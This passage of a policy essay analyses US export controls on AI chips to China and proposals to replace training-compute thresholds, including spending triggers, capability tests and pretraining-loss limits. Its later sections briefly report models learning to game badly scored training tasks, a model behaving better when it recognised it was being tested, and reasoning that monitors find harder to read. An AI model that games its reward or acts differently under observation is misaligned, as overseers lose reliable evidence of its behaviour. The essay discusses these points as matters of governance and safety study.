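BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of that route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of aggregate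 TPP. Sites that work as one are counted together. The rule exempts shopping and social media companies' recommendation systems.

Because this limit adds up TPP, it covers fewer chips as hardware improves:

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| H100 | 758 |
| B200 | 334 |
| Rubin | 86 |

Better chip design therefore doesn't weaken the limit, but better algorithms do. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about four months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then a year from now the same cluster could train an equally good model in six weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take it more than ten years, so the rule blocks frontier-scale training abroad much more effectively than training at V3's scale.

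A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several operators whose sites aren't linked. It couldn't easily use the sites together for one training run, but it could split the work of running a finished model among them, because that requires little communication between sites.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file reports. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system introduced in the last days of the Biden administration and never enforced.

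### Policy in December 2026

The January and November rules are both in force. BIS presumes it will refuse sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, but it still considers H200 sales case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS issued the November rule without the usual consultation (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and is taking comments until January 19.

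Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the proper restrictions were in place and that older Nvidia chips needed no further ones. Many in Congress disagree. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It has not become law, and it would mostly write BIS's current practice into law, so the administration couldn't change it alone. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

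Each measure so far has left something out:

| Measure | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Fast chips with fast links | Fast chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | Memory, and links between many weaker chips |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | HBM already attached to a processor |
| April 2025 | Memory and link bandwidth | Memory capacity and the number of chips |
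| January 2026 | TPP, memory bandwidth and each product's share of sales | Memory capacity, links and total purchases |
| November 2026 | Computing power rented abroad | Rentals below the limit, and better algorithms |

### Controls on quantity

A country's computing power is the number of chips it has multiplied by the performance of each. Most of the rules above restrict the performance of each chip sold to China. Others restrict how many chips China can make for itself, and those limits are harder to offset through better design.

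Lithography is the clearest case. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the standard tool for making the most advanced chips, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. China's SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older machines, which must expose some layers several times to produce small enough features. This takes more machine time per wafer and increases the chance that a defect ruins a chip. The restriction therefore reduces both the quality of SMIC's transistors and the number of working chips it can make.

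HBM controls also act on quantity, because without foreign HBM Huawei has enough for only about 240,000 chips a year at the 2026 rate.

A Chinese designer could avoid SMIC's limits by ordering chips from TSMC in Taiwan, but US law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or tools. The law has been difficult to enforce. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million AI dies that Huawei obtained by ordering through other companies.

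The government responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule published in the Federal Register. Foundries must now presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence otherwise. One accepted form of evidence is confirmation from a trusted manufacturer or packager that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. A transistor count is much harder to game than a measure of speed, because designers can get more work out of 30 billion transistors but can't get more transistors than the foundry supplies. Under the November 2026 rule, designers in countries that need a licence have fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

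Design gains help Huawei, but they would have to be enormous to replace the chips it lacks. Nvidia's output for 2026 has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. When Nvidia moved from the H100 to the B200 on nearly the same process, performance per square millimetre rose by only 8% to 16%. Shorter number formats and better packaging bring larger gains, but Nvidia can use them too, so they raise both companies' output without closing the gap.

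### The dispute over efficiency

Critics of the controls make two arguments. One is that efficient methods let Chinese developers do without the best chips, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 seemed to show. The other is that shortages create a protected market for Chinese manufacturers, which will eventually replace Nvidia. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company stands to gain from selling more chips, called the controls a failure and said that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own technology.

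Supporters reply that efficiency gains multiply whatever computing power a country has. If one country has 10 times as much as another, and a new algorithm triples what each can do with its computing power, the ratio is still 10 to 1. If the algorithm helps more at larger scale, the ratio grows. Some of the supporters' best evidence is a 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

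A more efficient algorithm leaves the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute unchanged only if both countries learn it. So far the exchange of ideas has favoured the United States, because Chinese developers publish far more of their methods than American ones do. If a shortage of chips has made Chinese researchers more inventive, OpenAI and Anthropic can apply the results to many more chips than Chinese developers have.

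Whether a constant ratio matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If the danger is an opponent having even a few copies of a capable model, efficiency gains steadily undermine the controls, because the number of chips needed keeps falling. If the danger is an opponent running millions of agents or speeding up its research, the country with more chips keeps its advantage. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its reasons for the November rule. A small group with a few servers could do damage in any of these areas, but a state would need far more computing power to run large cyber campaigns continuously.

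### Chinese output and total compute

The estimates for 2026 partly support each side. The table below shows how long different stocks of chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, at 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed. The estimates of output and the data centre come from Epoch AI.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
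| Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 3 hours |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 3.3 days |
| H200-class sales approved by May 2026 | At least 880,000 | 3.3 days |
| Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM, 2026 | About 120,000 | 24 days |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 81,000 | 36 days |
| Limit on chips rented abroad | 758 | 10 years |

These times assume that all the chips could work on one run and that Huawei's would be as well utilised as Nvidia's. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips makes the second assumption doubtful. But even if Horinger took three times as long, it would finish in under four months. The critics are right that the controls can't keep China from training a model at the scale of most 2026 Claude models.

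The controls limit how often Chinese developers can do this and what else they can do at the same time. Many competing Chinese developers have to share the available chips, and each needs them for its own experiments, reinforcement learning and customers. If both sides run the same models equally efficiently, a 26-fold gap in new chips means about 26 times as many agents, or somewhat fewer where memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic.

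Besides newly made domestic chips, Chinese companies own imported and smuggled Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. In Epoch AI's data on large AI supercomputers in early 2025, 75% of the known computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of 5. The data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their computing power. Still, a ratio of 5 for the existing stock and 26 for new output would be consistent with China having depended heavily on foreign chips.

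If the ratio did move from 5 towards 26, Chinese developers would take longer to catch up. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the lag formula gives 11 months for a ratio of 5 and 22 months for a ratio of 26. Measured lags are shorter, at four to eight months, probably because followers can distil leaders' models and skip their failed experiments. The formula also compares individual developers, and a country can concentrate its chips in one of them. Controls on chip quantity should still lengthen the lag, but by how much is less certain, and so far the lag has been shorter than the gap in chips would suggest.

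The argument about Chinese substitutes is harder to settle. Huawei's growth and Meituan's reported training run on 50,000 domestic chips show that Chinese companies are replacing Nvidia where they have to. Selling them H200s might not have slowed this much. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then advising the White House, said China was rejecting the H200. If Beijing protects its chip industry anyway, US controls only partly explain the protected market. But the licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies themselves wanted to buy.

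In the short run, HBM supply and SMIC's manufacturing capacity limit Huawei's output more than demand does, so extra demand would add few chips. Over several years, sales and state support will pay for new factories, but on Epoch AI's estimates Nvidia would still be roughly 100-fold ahead of Huawei in 2028, counting only Huawei chips that use Chinese-made HBM. An earlier breakthrough in Chinese memory or lithography would narrow that gap more than another efficient algorithm would.

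On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through papers or open-source releases, so American companies could keep using it. But if China later kept new efficiency methods at home, Chinese companies could use them to get more out of their chips while American companies could not. The ratio of American to Chinese effective compute would then shrink even if China obtained no more chips.

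## Proposals to revise, supplement or replace compute thresholds

Better algorithms weaken training-compute thresholds quickly and chip controls more slowly. Regulators could move the threshold or instead measure a company's spending, its total compute, the abilities of its models or the chips it owns. Spending and chip counts are the easiest of these to check, but regulators can learn little about any one model from them. Tests of the finished model assess danger most directly, but their results arrive late and depend on access that developers control.

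| What the rule would measure | When the figure is available | Who could check it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's training compute | Before training | Cloud providers, roughly | Better algorithms |
| A company's spending | From budgets, then yearly accounts | Financial auditors | Cheaper hardware and better algorithms |
| A company's total compute | While the chips run | Cloud providers and inspectors | Better algorithms, but more slowly |
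| Capabilities | After at least some training | Outside testers with access to the model | More compute per answer than the tests used |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Auditors with access to the base model and its data | Reinforcement learning |
| Chips owned | When chips are sold or installed | Manufacturers and inspectors | Better algorithms |

### Moving the number

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued that thresholds should be flexible and easy to update because technology changes quickly. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, while California's officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. Deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold is harder than making it easy to update.

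Suppose a regulator starts at 10^26 FLOP, algorithms improve threefold a year, and the performance a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year. The right adjustment depends on what the threshold is for:

| Aim | Yearly adjustment | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models above a fixed level of capability | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Cover training runs above a fixed cost | Multiply by 1.49 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
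| Apply both adjustments | Divide by about 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The combined index holds neither capability nor training cost constant. After three years, a model at the new threshold would have 3.3 times the effective compute of a model at the old threshold in the first year, and would cost a twenty-seventh as much to train. The AI Act makes this mistake more likely by directing the Commission to take both trends into account together. A regulator who cares about both capability and cost would do better with two tests, such as a compute threshold that falls over time and a separate test of the company's size.

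Even an index for capability alone would be unreliable, because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough. After three years, the fixed-capability threshold would fall to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if progress were twofold a year, but to 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it were fivefold. AI companies hold the best evidence, and METR could not publish most of what it found most informative at Anthropic.

Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest current training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 FLOP threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That made sense when the best models also had the biggest training runs. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal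 research.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP if Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 is right and no run was larger. Once Anthropic trained the 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP model that Nesov expects next, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. Anthropic's decision to train a larger model would thus change the legal status of its earlier models and of other companies' models without making any of them safer.

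### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the paper suggests that legislators could count only spending on compute.

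American law already takes this approach with large banks, supervising those with at least $250 billion in assets more closely whatever products they sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the approach suits industries whose products change quickly, and where a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drugs are different, since a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next.

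A spending test also avoids questions about what counts as training compute. One is whether to count the work repeated when a run fails and restarts from an earlier copy. Another is how to treat a new model trained below the threshold if its architecture was developed with the help of a model above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could answer such questions, but they expect different states to answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

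Their other argument is that some risks don't come from any one model. A developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Dozens of small models working together could be more dangerous than one big model, even if each is far below the threshold. A company-wide duty to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not depend on the size of the models involved, although the legislature would still have to widen SB 53's short list of reportable incidents.

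Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change less quickly than their models. But those companies' budgets do change quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion trigger based on compute spending would therefore have missed Anthropic in 2023, though the company was spending that much about every nine days by the third quarter of 2026.

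A fixed dollar amount also buys more every year. At $56 million per 10^26 FLOP training run, a company could train almost 18 such models for $1 billion. At the same growth rates as before, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a dollar trigger meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to drop from $1 billion to $50 million in two years. At $50 million, it would cover many companies that pose little risk.

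Spending therefore identifies companies at the frontier well, but not those a few months behind. For new companies, it works better than a revenue test, because one that raised $3 billion and spent half of it on research would be covered before it had any customers.

### Counting all of a company's compute

A regulator could also count computing operations across a whole company, including those used for experiments, failed runs, teacher models and synthetic data, which are hard to assign to any one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends a similarly broad count even for individual models. It argues that leaving out discarded work and repeated computation would let developers keep much of their development process outside oversight.

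In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that developers could publish: how they allocate compute, how much of the research AI systems do themselves, and how well people oversee AI agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the first results. In one week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Among research that relied on AI, the share was about 12%.

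Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that improved both safety and capability. It also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training does, so the share is a poor measure of effort. The bigger problem for a regulator is that a company could double its research compute without changing either share.

A company's total compute would be much more informative than the compute used in its final training run. At $56 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A rule that covers only the final run leaves out nearly everything the company does with its chips, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of one run has become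 a poor guide to capability.

Algorithmic progress would weaken a threshold on a company's total compute more slowly than a threshold for one model. A developer that saves operations on its main training run will probably spend them on more experiments, so its total stays high. But the total doesn't show which model is dangerous, and a company with a popular product could use most of its chips to answer customers' questions. To be useful, a report would have to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, and regulators would need a common method for doing so. Anthropic describes its own measures as prototypes that still need common methods across companies and independent verification.

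### Testing capabilities

A law could base its requirements on tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Efficiency gains don't weaken such a rule, because the tests measure what a model can do regardless of how many operations went into training it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds have different functions and can't replace each other. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute is a worse one, but capability tests come too late to guide the precautions a developer takes before training starts.

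Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous capabilities as the legal trigger because a company whose duties begin when it finds such a capability has a reason not to look. Experts also disagree about which test results should cause alarm, and one purpose of regulation is to help settle that. The objection is much weaker if another trigger, such as spending, determines which companies must run the tests. The results could then determine how strict the companies' remaining duties are.

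Scores also depend on how much compute the tester allows for each answer. A law would have to specify that amount and raise it as users could afford more.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to exceed these limits until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

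Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 50%, the loss is 0.69. If better training raises it to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. Perplexity, the term in Pachocki's title, is e^loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Loss reflects algorithmic progress that a compute count misses. A new algorithm that reaches the same loss with a third of the operations cuts the compute figure by two-thirds but leaves the loss figure unchanged. Pachocki's other reasons for using loss, as summarised by 机器之心, are that it reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't max out as easily as a benchmark, and can warn of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when they can still decide not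 to continue.

Kaplan thinks loss has serious problems as the basis for a limit, though he agrees that it is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a tightening limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

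Kaplan also argues that developers could distort the measure by worsening a model's pretraining loss, and would lose little or no business, because customers pay for the finished model and never see that figure. Making a model look weak on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that at once, but might struggle to tell whether an ordinary change to the training objective was made for research reasons or to stay within the limit.

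Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier way to make a model more capable. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model trained heavily on a badly scored task can learn to raise its score without doing the task.

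As further evidence, Kaplan published the results of an automated audit of four Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. 机器之心 gives the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

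OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so the argument that a loss limit would make AI more dangerous remains a plausible guess.

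The objection about reinforcement learning is much better supported, but it applies only to using loss alone. Larsen and colleagues still favour Pachocki's proposal because it would slow at least one source of progress and could be amended later. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent that.

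Any shared limit would also need a shared measurement. The 13 OpenAI losses that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed come from the company's private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small and that scores depend on the tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a common test set. That seems right, but auditors would also have to inspect each developer's training data and code, which companies guard closely.

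### Kaplan's combined proposal

机器之心 reports that Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to its employees', so they could test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Developers would also wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

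These measurements cover each other's gaps fairly well. If a developer moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, loss would stop falling but the capability score would keep rising. If the developer kept its best model for internal use, the evaluators could still test that model. The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so it doesn't depend on a count of operations.

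The measure of AI's role in research needs the most outside checking. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To get that figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how much of each task AI had done, and had a separate Claude model grade the answers. The increase is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it. But a regulator could hardly base a legal limit on a number calculated by the regulated company's own product.

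The proposal also doesn't specify which combination of results should stop a developer. That may be acceptable in a voluntary agreement, where companies can discuss borderline cases. But companies need to know in advance whether a statute covers them, which is a reason to keep compute or spending as the trigger and use Kaplan's measurements to decide what happens next. Access to evidence matters as much as the choice of measurement, because evaluators inside a company are of limited use to the public if the company can remove most of their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

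### Tracking the hardware

Heim and Koessler distinguish limits on training from limits on possessing computing infrastructure, which a company can use both to train and to run models. A chip registry would apply limits on possession by recording who owns each AI chip and where it is. With on-chip verification, each chip would also sign a record of its location or the work it has done, which an inspector could compare with the developer's own account.

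No jurisdiction examined in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has on-chip verification yet, so it could be added to the rules later, but regulators can't yet use it in place of self-reporting. A registry is closer to existing practice, since the US rule on renting chips abroad already uses the combined performance of the chips at a site, at least for certain customers.

A registry would be large but manageable. Nvidia and Huawei together should make about 7.4 million AI chips in 2026, and most go to a small number of buyers. Older chips built without on-chip verification are a bigger difficulty. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, those sold before verification was introduced would make up 40% of total computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

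Better algorithms work against this. If their efficiency triples each year, then after three years the old chips could do as much as 27 times as many chips can today, although their share of the total had fallen to 6%. Even a perfect record of operations would not make a compute threshold a better guide to capability, though it would make the threshold enforceable. A developer could truthfully report 5 × 10^25 FLOP and still have the best model in the world.

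Hardware could also give developers a reason to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. This would work as long as developers need those chips to compete, which they still do, given how much the leading companies spend on compute.

### Agreements to pause or pace training

An agreement between countries to slow AI development would probably rely on monitoring large clusters, since nobody can inspect every computer. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is a problem for such agreements. One commenter on backslashN's post concluded from the disclosure that frontier training takes less compute than people thought, and also that better algorithms may be easier to find.

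A simple calculation shows how much each of these matters. Suppose an agreement monitors every cluster with more than 1,000 H100s or the equivalent. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of exactly that size performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The table gives the time until better algorithms bring a given capability within reach of that one-year run, depending on how much compute the capability takes today:

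| Compute needed today | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 11.8 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |

The training run would take another year. The estimate also assumes that a small group has the best algorithms and uses them as well as a leading company does, which is a generous assumption.

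Nesov's reply to backslashN is, in effect, that we don't know which row applies. If the most dangerous capabilities first appear in models much larger than today's, an agreement has several years before unmonitored clusters can produce them. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP already have these capabilities, it may have less than two years. Anthropic's figures don't settle this, because a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can still lack the capabilities that an agreement is meant to prevent.

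The speed of algorithmic progress makes at least as much difference, and an agreement could change it. Plan A, a proposal discussed by backslashN, would publish new algorithms, which would let small projects benefit from everyone's research. Restricting the compute that companies use for experiments would have the opposite effect. If this cut the rate of progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the time in every row would be 2.7 times as long, but researchers might be able to make the same discoveries with fewer experiments.

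Negotiators could also extend monitoring to smaller clusters. With efficiency gains of 3-fold a year, cutting the limit from 1,000 H100s to 100 would add 2.1 years to every row of the table. It would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit.

A limit on training alone has a different weakness, which Larsen and colleagues call overhang. If companies stop training larger models but continue their research, they accumulate better algorithms that they haven't used yet. Someone could steal those algorithms, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly make most of the progress that the limit had delayed. Larsen and colleagues therefore want limits on algorithmic research as well as on training. They still think a temporary slowdown can be worthwhile, as long as the benefit of the extra time outweighs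 the harm from the faster progress that might follow.

Small clusters can run only a limited number of copies of a finished model, so an agreement based on clusters could still prevent anyone from secretly automating AI research on a very large scale. It would offer much less protection against misuse that takes only a few copies, such as getting help with a biological weapon.
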